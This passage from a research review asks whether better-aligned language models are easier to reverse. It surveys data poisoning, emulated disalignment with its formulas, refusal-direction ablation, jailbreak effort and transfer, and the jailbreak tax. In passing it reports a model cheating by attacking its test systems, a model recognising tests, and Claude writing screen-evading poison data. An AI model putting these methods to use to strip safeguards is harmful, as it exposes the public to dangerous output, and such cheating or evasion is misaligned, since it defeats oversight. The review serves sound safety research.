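In practice, bad examples would often be only a small part of a dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. For health advice, 25% was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code required 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary conversation. Only one became clearly misaligned, at 18%.

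Gulati and Raval report a much stronger effect, with a score of 39.1 out of 100 from a mixture that was only 10% racist. But they give the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which all the data was racist and the trained addition to the weights was smaller. One of the two figures may be a mistake.

Adding clean data does not always help. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden fault when mixed with clean data. Checking the data before training can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model, and Claude eventually succeeded.

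In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in a harmful capability between an open model and an unrestricted leading model. The training transferred ability rather than values, since the open models had already stopped refusing harmful requests before it began and the answers they learned from contained nothing misaligned.

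## Whether a better-aligned model is easier to reverse

Most experiments on steering, jailbreaks and fine-tuning try to reverse the alignment of a single model. They show that reversal is often possible. To test the stronger claim that a better-aligned model is easier to reverse, researchers need models that differ in how well they are aligned and in as little else as possible, and few studies have them.

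### Ordinary behaviour, effort and damage

The claim that a better-aligned model is easier to reverse mixes three things that researchers can measure separately. Ordinary behaviour is how reliably a model follows its developers' intentions when nobody is attacking it. Effort is the time, money, computation or examples needed to reverse its alignment. Damage is how bad its answers are afterwards.

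The effort needed to reverse a model's alignment is separate from the damage the model can do afterwards. A model with better ordinary behaviour could take ten times the effort to reverse and still do as much damage as any other, or it could take the same effort and do more damage. West and Aydin are talking about effort when they suggest that a better-aligned model may be easier to misalign. Zhou and colleagues, who devised emulated disalignment, make a claim about damage, starting from the idea that more work on safety creates more potential for harm if someone manages to reverse it.

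The size of the change can also be misleading. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests and a better-aligned model to 2%, and an attack raises both rates to 80%. The rate rises by 60 points for the first model and 78 for the second, but the two are now equally harmful. The better-aligned model changed more because it started from a lower rate, so the larger change is not a sign that its alignment backfired.

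### How emulated disalignment works

Emulated disalignment uses the same rearranged formula as DPO. Anyone who has both the base model and the aligned model can recover the reward by comparing them, up to a term that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) / β = log p_aligned(y) − log p_base(y) + log Z(x)

Zhou and colleagues checked that the difference between the two models behaves like a safety reward. For the same harmful requests, it was consistently higher for answers people had preferred as safe than for answers they had rejected as harmful.

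The next step is to imagine training the base model to make this reward as low as possible, with the usual penalty for drifting:

maximise the average of −a · r(x, y) / β, minus KL(p ‖ p_base)

The number a sets how hard the training pushes. As with swapped preference labels, the ideal result is the base model reweighted against the reward:

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(−a · r(x, y) / β)

Replacing the reward with the difference between the two models gives

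p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1+a) / p_aligned(y)^a

Nobody has to do the training, because software can sample from this combination directly. It applies the formula to each token in turn, which only approximates the result for whole answers.

Setting a to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to −1 gives the aligned model. A positive a moves the base model in the opposite direction from alignment. Because the method starts from the base model, it doesn't have to undo alignment first, unlike reversed training of an aligned model.

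Suppose that a model can only comply or refuse, that the base model complies 60% of the time and that a is 0.5:

| Aligned model complies | Weight of complying | Weight of refusing | Combination complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6^1.5 / 0.1^0.5 = 1.47 | 0.4^1.5 / 0.9^0.5 = 0.27 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.6^1.5 / 0.01^0.5 = 4.65 | 0.4^1.5 / 0.99^0.5 = 0.25 | 95% |

The safer aligned model produces the more compliant combination, which looks like a small example of the alignment paradox. But the attacker also chooses a, and the formula depends only on the ratio a / β, so doubling the strength of the alignment has the same effect as doubling a. With the aligned model that complies 10% of the time, raising a from 0.5 to about 0.96 also makes the combination comply 95% of the time.

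In theory, then, a strongly aligned model gives the attacker no advantage over a weakly aligned one. Any practical advantage must come from the quality of the difference between the two models. Weak training might leave a difference that is mostly noise, and increasing the coefficient a would magnify that noise too.

### What the combined models wrote

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters per model. They took 200 harmless and 200 harmful requests from each of three datasets and had two automatic classifiers judge the answers. The table gives the average percentages of harmful answers. A system prompt told both single models and the base model in each combination to be malicious.

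| Family | Base model | Aligned model | Base model contrasted with itself | Base and aligned combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

(The Alpaca "base" had learned to follow instructions, but without safety training.)

The fair comparison is with the base model, since anyone who can run the combination already has the base model. The combinations gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as many harmful answers as the base models did. Most attacks on an aligned model recover behaviour that the base model would have shown anyway, whereas here adding the aligned model made the results worse than those from the base model alone.

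Some of the increase occurred without an aligned model. The researchers replaced the aligned model in the formula with a second copy of the base model, which they instructed to be harmless. With Llama-2, this produced 6.7 of the 15.7 points of increase, and the aligned model added the other 9.0. With Alpaca, the base model alone accounted for two thirds of the increase.

The combinations also gave harmful answers to harmless questions. On the harmless requests in one dataset, one of the classifiers rated 5.3% of the base Llama-2 model's answers as harmful, compared with 23.5% of the combination's. When asked why turkey became the Thanksgiving dish, the combination answered with a tirade against Americans. This goes beyond removing refusals, because there was nothing to refuse. But the system prompt had asked for malice, and the researchers think the prompt supplied the first few hostile words,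 which then made the rest of the answer more hostile.

Much of the harmful output was abuse rather than competent help. For example, the output for a question about abandoned buildings turned into remarks about race and crime. The percentages are therefore little evidence of whether the combinations could help someone do something dangerous.

Because three of the families share a vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues could also combine base models with aligned models from other families, using the same value of a throughout. They did this to show that the method works across families, but the results also allow a rough test of the strong claim. Here the aligned models run from safest to least safe, judged by their harmful rates in the first table:

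| Base model | Alone | With Llama-2's aligned model (2.1) | With Llama-1's (5.5) | With Alpaca's (9.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 42.2 | 41.3 | 31.8 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 47.0 |

For two of the three base models, combining them with a safer aligned model gave a more harmful result, as the formula predicts for a fixed *a*. The Alpaca base was most harmful when combined with its own aligned version, even though that was the least safe of the three aligned models. With only three aligned models, which differ in many ways besides safety, these results are suggestive at most.

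### Changing only the strength of alignment

A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues is much closer to a proper test. They fine-tuned a base model on a dataset of conversations with preferred and rejected answers, then aligned copies of it with DPO at seven strengths, with the largest value of 1 / β 64 times the smallest. They combined each copy with the base model at five values of a. For comparison, they trained seven more copies directly towards harm by reversing the reward. A reward model trained on the same preferences scored all the models' answers to harmful requests.

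Over most of the range, the safer the aligned copy was, the more harmful the combination became, and increasing a strengthened the effect. Even at a = 1, the combinations were more harmful than the copies trained directly towards harm. This was unexpected, because the combination is supposed to only approximate such training, which took far more computation.

The pattern broke down when the alignment was strongest. In that case, the combinations were much less harmful than the directly trained copies, and increasing a made them even less harmful. The answers had become too short to do much harm. The researchers suspect that adjusting one token at a time can't make the coordinated changes to a whole answer that strong disalignment requires.

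Another possible cause is that the method favours whatever the aligned model avoids most, and a well-trained model avoids gibberish as well as harm. Suppose that a harmful token has a probability of 0.5 under the base model and 0.01 under the aligned model, while a meaningless token has probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰. With a = 0.5, the harmful token gets about 35 times the weight of the meaningless token. With a = 1, the meaningless token gets four times the weight of the harmful token. In the tests on published models, the harmful rate also rose and then fell as a increased, and some answers ended in strings of symbols. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all followed this pattern.

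This experiment is the most direct support for a version of the strong claim, because the aligned copies differed only in how strongly they were aligned. But it concerns damage, and can't show that better alignment makes reversal easier, because the attacker only had to run two models side by side, which took the same effort for every copy.

Even for damage, a comparison at a fixed a was almost bound to give this result if real training behaves anything like the formula. A fairer comparison would use the most harmful value of a for each aligned copy. In the experiment, the most strongly aligned copies generally needed a smaller a for the method to work, as one would expect if only a / β matters. If the copies turned out to be equally harmful at their worst values of a, stronger alignment would only let the attacker use a smaller a.

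### Older and newer open models

If better alignment makes a model easier to reverse, newer models might be easier to edit than older ones, because developers have kept working on safety training. People who edit models have reported the opposite. The developer of one editing method says deleting a refusal direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer open model released 9 to 23 months apart.

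Every model got the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the opening of its answers to harmless prompts. Young used three kinds of edit based on refusal directions, plus a fourth on the smallest pair. He also used the developer's newer method, which adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce similar internal outputs to harmless ones, without estimating a direction. The table gives the percentage of 972 new harmful requests that each model refused, with the older release first. The direction-based figures are averages over the edits.

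| Pair | Unedited | After direction-based edits | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

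After direction-based edits, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of the older ones. In none of these pairs was the newer model clearly easier to edit this way. The evidence that newer models are harder to edit is also limited, because the edits are unreliable. When Young repeated the ten searches on the smallest pair with different random numbers, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point increase for the newer method disappeared. Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than this run-to-run variation.

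The results also depended on which requests were tested. The newer Gemma kept more of its refusal behavior than the older one after direction-based edits, but this increase came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. On the four public test sets, the newer model kept 6.8 points less than the older one.

The edits removed the newer Mistral model's extra refusals. Before the edits, it refused 17.9 points more than the older model, and afterwards the two were nearly level. Refusal fell by 60 points in the newer model and 41 in the older one, but the larger drop doesn't show that better alignment made removal easier, because the newer model started higher.

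The two unedited OLMo models refused almost equally often, but direction-based edits left nearly three times as much refusal in the newer one. A model's refusal rate in ordinary use is evidently a poor predictor of how well its refusals withstand editing. Young mentions, as a possible reason, that training a small OLMo model with more varied refusal openings had made such edits less effective. The newer method removed most refusals from both OLMo models, so the added resistance was specific to direction-based edits.

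An attacker would presumably keep whichever edit worked best. If only the most successful edit of each model counts, the newer release kept 0.3 to 13.3 points more refusal in four pairs and 26.0 points less in the Gemma pair. Most of these differences are within run-to-run variation.

The refusals that remain after a fixed search only indirectly measure how much effort it would take to remove them all. Edited copies published by other people refused much less than Young's best, at 1.4% against 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% against 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B, so his figures are closer to an upper limit on the refusals that survive editing. A second classifier judged about three quarters of the non-refusing answers in the four larger pairs to be harmful, and using harmful answers as the measure did not change the overall conclusions.

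The comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment, because the older and newer models in each pair also differ in size, training data and often architecture. In the Gemma and OLMo models, rescaling lets part of a deleted direction return. When Young corrected one kind of edit for this, the correction helped more on the newer model of each pair, but most of the difference between the two OLMo models remained.

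### Hours of expert work

With closed models, researchers can measure effort more directly by timing people who try to jailbreak them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has done this with the cooperation of leading AI companies. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one system, but more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

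The institute had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. Once jailbroken, the systems answered almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Jailbreaking therefore took much more effort, but a successful jailbreak did about as much damage as before, which is the opposite of what emulated disalignment showed.

The factor of 40 is a rough comparison. In the first test, the expert used an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering it, while the second test required a new attack. Each figure also comes from a single system. Davies, who leads this work, calls time a rough metric in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk that gives more detail.

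One of Davies's comparisons is more useful for the strong claim because it holds the model fixed. Jailbreaking that model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general alignment can't explain this thirtyfold difference. He attributes it to the company's investment in safeguards for a narrow range of subjects, either separate classifiers or extra training. The latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about 5 hours.

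Greater capability does not seem to explain the increase in effort either. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097).

Cost is another measure of effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. Two cost less than $300 each to jailbreak, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. However, the news site Forkast reports that AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, so a higher cost does not make a model immune.

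### The model without its filters

Most of these figures describe whole products. A company can add classifiers that block harmful requests and answers without changing the model. If a jailbreak then takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes, the model itself may be as easy to reverse as before, so the result is not evidence for or against a claim about alignment. The same is true of the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models by their safeguards.

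Testers need to be able to switch off the filters outside the model. In an update on its work with AISI, OpenAI says it gave the institute versions of its models with certain guardrails removed and disabled selected safeguards so that testers could probe parts of the system separately.

OpenAI also tests its models without their filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes refusals trained into the model from classifiers that monitor it and from later detection of misuse. On a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

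This gap probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes jailbreak tests on the model alone, explains that attacker models wrote its fixed prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. Two other results are more informative. An attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training wrote half of the fixed prompts, and Astra still refused at high rates. In another test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every one of a set number of attempts. It did better than earlier models on that test too.

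In OpenAI's tests, Astra also appeared better aligned in ordinary use. In one test, a model given a very hard task could cheat by attacking the systems around it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests.

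Astra behaved better than its predecessor when nobody was attacking it, and it was harder to jailbreak even with its filters off. For jailbreaks, this is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts. But this is a single comparison by OpenAI, which makes both models, and it warns that Astra sometimes recognises tests and that an absence of failures does not prove it reliable. More importantly, OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to resist jailbreaks. The result therefore shows that a developer can improve ordinary behaviour and make attacks harder at the same time, but not how better ordinary behaviour alone would have affected jailbreaks.

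A successful jailbreak could still do more damage with Astra, because it is the first model that OpenAI rates as having critical cyber capabilities. The added danger comes from those capabilities, and a poorly aligned model that had them would help an attacker even without a jailbreak.

### An experiment that would isolate alignment

Studies that follow one model through its training avoid some of these problems, and most suggest that alignment makes a model harder to reverse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found OLMo-3 harder to steer towards malice after DPO, and Anil and colleagues needed more example dialogues to jailbreak a model as its alignment training went on. The main evidence against this is the fivefold difference in β that Wolf and colleagues found between a chat model and its base model, but they measured it with prompts in different formats. Studies also disagree on whether a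 clearer internal separation between two behaviours makes steering easier.

A better test could build on Zhou and colleagues' second experiment. Researchers would align copies of one base model at several strengths, using the same data and algorithm. They would measure how each copy behaves on requests that contain no attack, including how often it refuses harmless ones. They would also check that the copies remain equally capable, and leave out any training aimed at resisting jailbreaks or edits. Another copy would get the same amount of training on material unrelated to values, because further training of any kind might make a model easier or harder to change.

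To measure effort, researchers would set a target, such as expressing the opposite stance in half of all answers, and find the minimum each method needs to reach it. This could be the number of example dialogues for jailbreaks, the number of training examples for fine-tuning, and the size of the vector relative to the activations it changes for steering. The attacker would have to tune each method separately for every copy of the model. Otherwise, the comparison would favour whichever copy suited the chosen setting, as may have happened in emulated disalignment, where the parameter *a* was fixed.

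Measuring damage requires the opposite setup, in which the budget is fixed and the answers are rated for how harmful and competent they are. Both comparisons should include the base model, because if its answers are already more harmful and competent than those of any reversed copy, an attacker who has it gains nothing by reversing an aligned model.

The experiment would also need repetition. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a single search had a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. If other methods vary as much, then researchers would need about seven runs at each strength before a 10-point difference between two strengths exceeded twice its standard error:

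2 × 9.2 × √(2 / 7) ≈ 9.8

The strong claim predicts that reversing a model takes steadily less effort as its ordinary behaviour improves. If the effort rises but the damage possible at a fixed budget also rises, West and Aydin would be wrong that reversal gets easier, but Zhou and colleagues would be right that alignment adds to the potential for harm. The answer could also differ by method, because emulated disalignment uses the aligned model as a guide to what to avoid, while a jailbreak has to overcome that model's training.

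## How far each method carries over to other models and tasks

The effort needed to reverse a model's alignment also depends on how much existing work someone can reuse. An edit that removes refusal in English may not work in other languages, and an attack on one model may fail on another. Prompts developed on an open model may also work on a closed one, even though only the provider has access to its weights and activations. A model that has stopped refusing may still be bad at the task, and success in any one of these respects is little evidence of success in the others.

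### New requests and other languages

The refusal direction carries over well between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They computed the direction from the English requests alone, in models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Deleting it made the models comply with many more harmful requests in every language.

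They then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Deleting any one of these directions raised compliance to nearly 90% or more in every language in which the models had reliably refused before. Yoruba was the exception, because the models refused less often in it to begin with. Before any edit, the models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of 572 harmful requests in English, 7.9% to 29.2% in Korean and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba. Deleting the English direction still raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%.

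Wang and colleagues explain both results by comparing activations. The refusal directions from different languages are nearly parallel, so deleting one largely deletes the others. But outside English, the models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along the refusal direction is above 5. If a harmful request reaches 8 in English but only 4 in Yoruba, the model refuses the first and answers the second, even though the direction is the same.

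Machine translation probably adds some error to these figures, because the researchers used it to translate the requests and then to translate the answers into English for a classifier to judge. The classifier checked only whether the model had complied, so a poor answer in Yoruba counts as much as a good one.

A model can refuse equally often in different languages and still take a different stance in each. Ko's edited Qwen never refused, but it leaned further towards Beijing's position on Taiwan's status in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones.

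Edits also have to work on new requests, and good results on the requests used to design them are a useful but unreliable guide to whether they will. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the editing method that did best on the 100 requests used for the search also did best on new requests in only 7 of 12 comparisons, though chance would have given about three.

### Why a vector from one model does not fit another

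Each network develops its own coordinates during training, so the thousandth number in one model's activations is usually unrelated to the thousandth in another's. Suppose model A represents harm as (1, 0) and long answers as (0, 1), while model B represents harm as (0, 1) and long answers as (−1, 0). Adding A's harm vector to B's activations would only make B's answers shorter. Adding a vector from one model to another is impossible when their activations differ in size, as they do for Zamba2 7B (3,584 numbers) and Llama 3.1 8B (4,096).

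In the example, a quarter turn converts A's coordinates into B's:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

For real models, researchers have to estimate such a map. They run the same prompts through both models and put the activations into two matrices, X_A and X_B, with one column per prompt. They then look for the matrix W that minimises

‖W X_A − X_B‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures how far the converted activations are from the real ones, and the second penalizes large entries in W. A stricter version allows only rotations, which preserve lengths and angles. Both versions need activations from both models, so neither works with closed models.

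Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this between models with very different designs. Llama and Mistral are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier tokens. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which instead updates a running summary of the text. They mapped the refusal direction from one model to the other and deleted it there. As a control, they mapped a random direction and removed any overlap with the second model's own refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer:

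| From → to | Unedited | Own direction deleted | Mapped direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
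| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

The mapped direction worked far better than the random one in every row. But this is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks. If W converts individual activations well, it also converts their averages, so

W (A's harmful average − A's harmless average) ≈ B's harmful average − B's harmless average

The right-hand side is B's own refusal direction. Because the researchers fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts, a flexible map could produce that direction even if the two models had little else in common.

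Bosco and Srinivasan recognised this problem and repeated the test with rotations. Deleting the rotated Llama direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate of unsafe answers to 44.0%, against 9.0% for a random direction. The result was less clear in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, at 54.7% against 32.3%. A rotation can turn any one direction into any other, so their argument that a rotation can't create a refusal direction doesn't fully settle the matter.

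Another of their tests is more convincing. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from one model's activations, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space and tested it on categories of harm left out of the training. Its accuracy across categories had a correlation of 0.99 with that of Falcon-Mamba's own classifier. This suggests that the models organise harmful requests in a similar way, beyond sharing a single axis.

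The choice of where to measure the direction did not carry over so simply. At the strengths the researchers used, adding a direction estimated from the residual stream made Falcon-Mamba's text incoherent. Adding a direction estimated from what each layer adds to that stream made the model refuse properly.

Mapping saves an attacker very little work, because anyone who can record a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests can compute its refusal direction without help from another model. Deleting the mapped direction did work better than deleting the model's own in three rows of the table, but perhaps only because these deletions were fairly weak. They made about 50% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe, whereas Arditi and colleagues reached 85% with Llama-3 8B on a different test. Defenders may gain more. With few labelled examples and a false alarm rate of 5%, a mapped direction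 detected 74.2% of harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed from the same examples in Falcon-Mamba itself.

### From open models to closed ones

Jailbreak prompts can be tried on other models without conversion, because every language model takes text as input. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that prompts found automatically on small open models could also work on closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that their success rates were over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

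The 2023 method hardly transfers to newer models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested prompts developed on Qwen3-8B against two closed reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2023 method succeeded 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the newest method reached 64.0% and 71.3%. Developers seem to have dealt with the 2023 attack without preventing transfer in general. But both closed models are from 2025, and the prompts had already succeeded on Qwen3-8B, so these rates don't measure how easily someone could jailbreak a current closed model.

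More recent results differ widely between developers. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B transferred best to several families of open models and worst to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Gemini models in between. The average success rate was 44% across five other Qwen2.5 models and 35% across four Llama models. Success rates did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The prompts worked 50.2% of the time on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 24.0% on one with 11 billion, but among the Qwen2.5 models they worked most often on the largest, at 56.5%.

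Success rates like these can mislead unless researchers also report the rate without an attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images prepared on an open model with 7 billion parameters. The best of them had a success rate of 26% on GPT-5, compared with 24% without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the images lowered the rate from 30% to between 16% and 20%. The researchers attribute the weak transfer to the large difference in size between the open model and its targets.

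Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a more general explanation. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. For each pair of models, they measured a jailbreak's strength by the average rating of the first model's ten answers, and counted it as successful on the second model if the best of that model's ten answers was rated above 0.5 out of 1.

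To compare two models without matching their coordinates, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, and measured how much the two sets of neighbours agreed:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

If half of a prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the models share 50 of 150 distinct neighbours, a similarity of 0.33.

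When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A further experiment suggests that similarity between models is one cause of jailbreak transfer. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions while preserving its own refusals. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the imitator to the original, although the training had included none of the original's answers to harmful requests. The researchers used only open models, so they did not test whether imitation works as well against a closed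 one.

Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks on weaker models did not necessarily work on stronger ones. Prompts developed on a model with 70 billion parameters succeeded 92.0% of the time on one with 8 billion, but only 8.0% of the time on one with 20 billion. Prompts from a model with 120 billion parameters succeeded 70.0% and 72.0% of the time on the same two targets. Transfer evidently depends on how well the target resists attacks as well as how much it resembles the source.

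### Compliance compared with competence

Removing a model's refusals can reveal an ability only if the model has it. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking three sizes of a Qwen programming model to introduce a specified security flaw into safe code, a task that could help train software to detect such flaws. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time. The 7-billion model refused 73% of the requests from one dataset and 5% from another, and the 3-billion model almost never refused.

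After the researchers edited out refusal, the two larger models succeeded in 88% to 97% and 89% to 90% of cases, but the smallest succeeded in only 25% to 48%. The edit made the most difference to the largest model, which went from refusing everything to succeeding nearly every time. The smallest had little refusal to lose, so its failures must mostly reflect a lack of skill. The test covered only one well-known type of flaw, and harder tasks might also reveal a difference between the two larger models. The true success rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers checked by hand only the code that an automatic detector had flagged.

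Another study appears to show that refusal removal increases danger without increasing usefulness. David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing faulty code. They also gave them ten requests outside that permitted use. All figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Security score | Refusal of security tasks | Unsafe compliance |
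|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random direction deleted | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions deleted | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites the third row as evidence that a model can comply without being competent. The general point is right, but this experiment could hardly have shown a large gain. The original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, and deleting the refusal direction reduced this to 11%. With so few extra attempts, the score could not have risen much unless the answers had improved. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.41, far more than eliminating refusals could have, so it must have taught the models either the skill or the kind of answer that the scoring rewarded.

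The rise in unsafe compliance is also imprecise, because it comes from only 30 answers, with ten requests put to each of three models. The number of unsafe answers rose from 3 to 14. An automatic rule counted an answer as unsafe if the model did not refuse and described a procedure, whether or not the procedure would work. The result therefore shows that the models became more willing to help with misuse, but not that they could. It is unclear why deleting four directions produced no such rise, but the difference is probably not just noise, since a repetition on one of the models gave the same contrast.

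Jailbreak prompts can damage a model's answers more than edits to the model do. Nikolić and colleagues, who introduced the jailbreak tax, found no clear relationship between how often an attack gets past refusals and how much it lowers accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of school mathematics questions reworded to sound dangerous, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. To check whether the strange wording was responsible, the researchers compared these results with those for versions of the same questions about unicorns and magic potions.

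The jailbreak tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for smaller ones. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that the tax falls as Claude models become more capable. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain the difference. Most of Zhu and colleagues' attacks put the request into a code, and a weak model that can't decode the question can't answer it. More capable models decode better, so their tax is lower. In the Llama tests, the attacks that reduced accuracy most reworded the question, and a larger model can't recover information lost in the rewording. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted only the best result, as a determined attacker would.

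Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the Claude models, they reduced it by 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy of five science tests and by 12.0% on the least. These tests use multiple-choice questions, which require much less than carrying out a plan. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% on a task that required the model to act as an agent. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% on the science tests, and refusals can't explain the larger drop. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance substantially on long tasks, even with a very capable model.

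### What each route needs

Most of the evidence on transfer is about refusal removal. None of these experiments mapped a vector for malice or a political stance from one model to another, or measured how competently a model pursues opposite values. The routes also require very different kinds of access:

| Route | Access needed | Transfer shown | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, or deleting a direction | The model's activations or weights | Deletion removes refusal in 14 languages; another model needs its own vector or a fitted map | Deleting refusal has little effect on most ability tests; strong steering makes text incoherent |
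| Jailbreaks | Prompts only | Success from 8% to 92% between open models in *ContextualJailbreak*; from 2% to 71% on two closed models, depending on the method | Accuracy losses from almost nothing to 92% |
| Value editors | The model's answers and a second model to rewrite them | Small correctors work on many models' answers, including GPT-4's, but researchers tested them only for making answers safer | Most facts survive small changes of emphasis; a refusal leaves nothing useful to rewrite |
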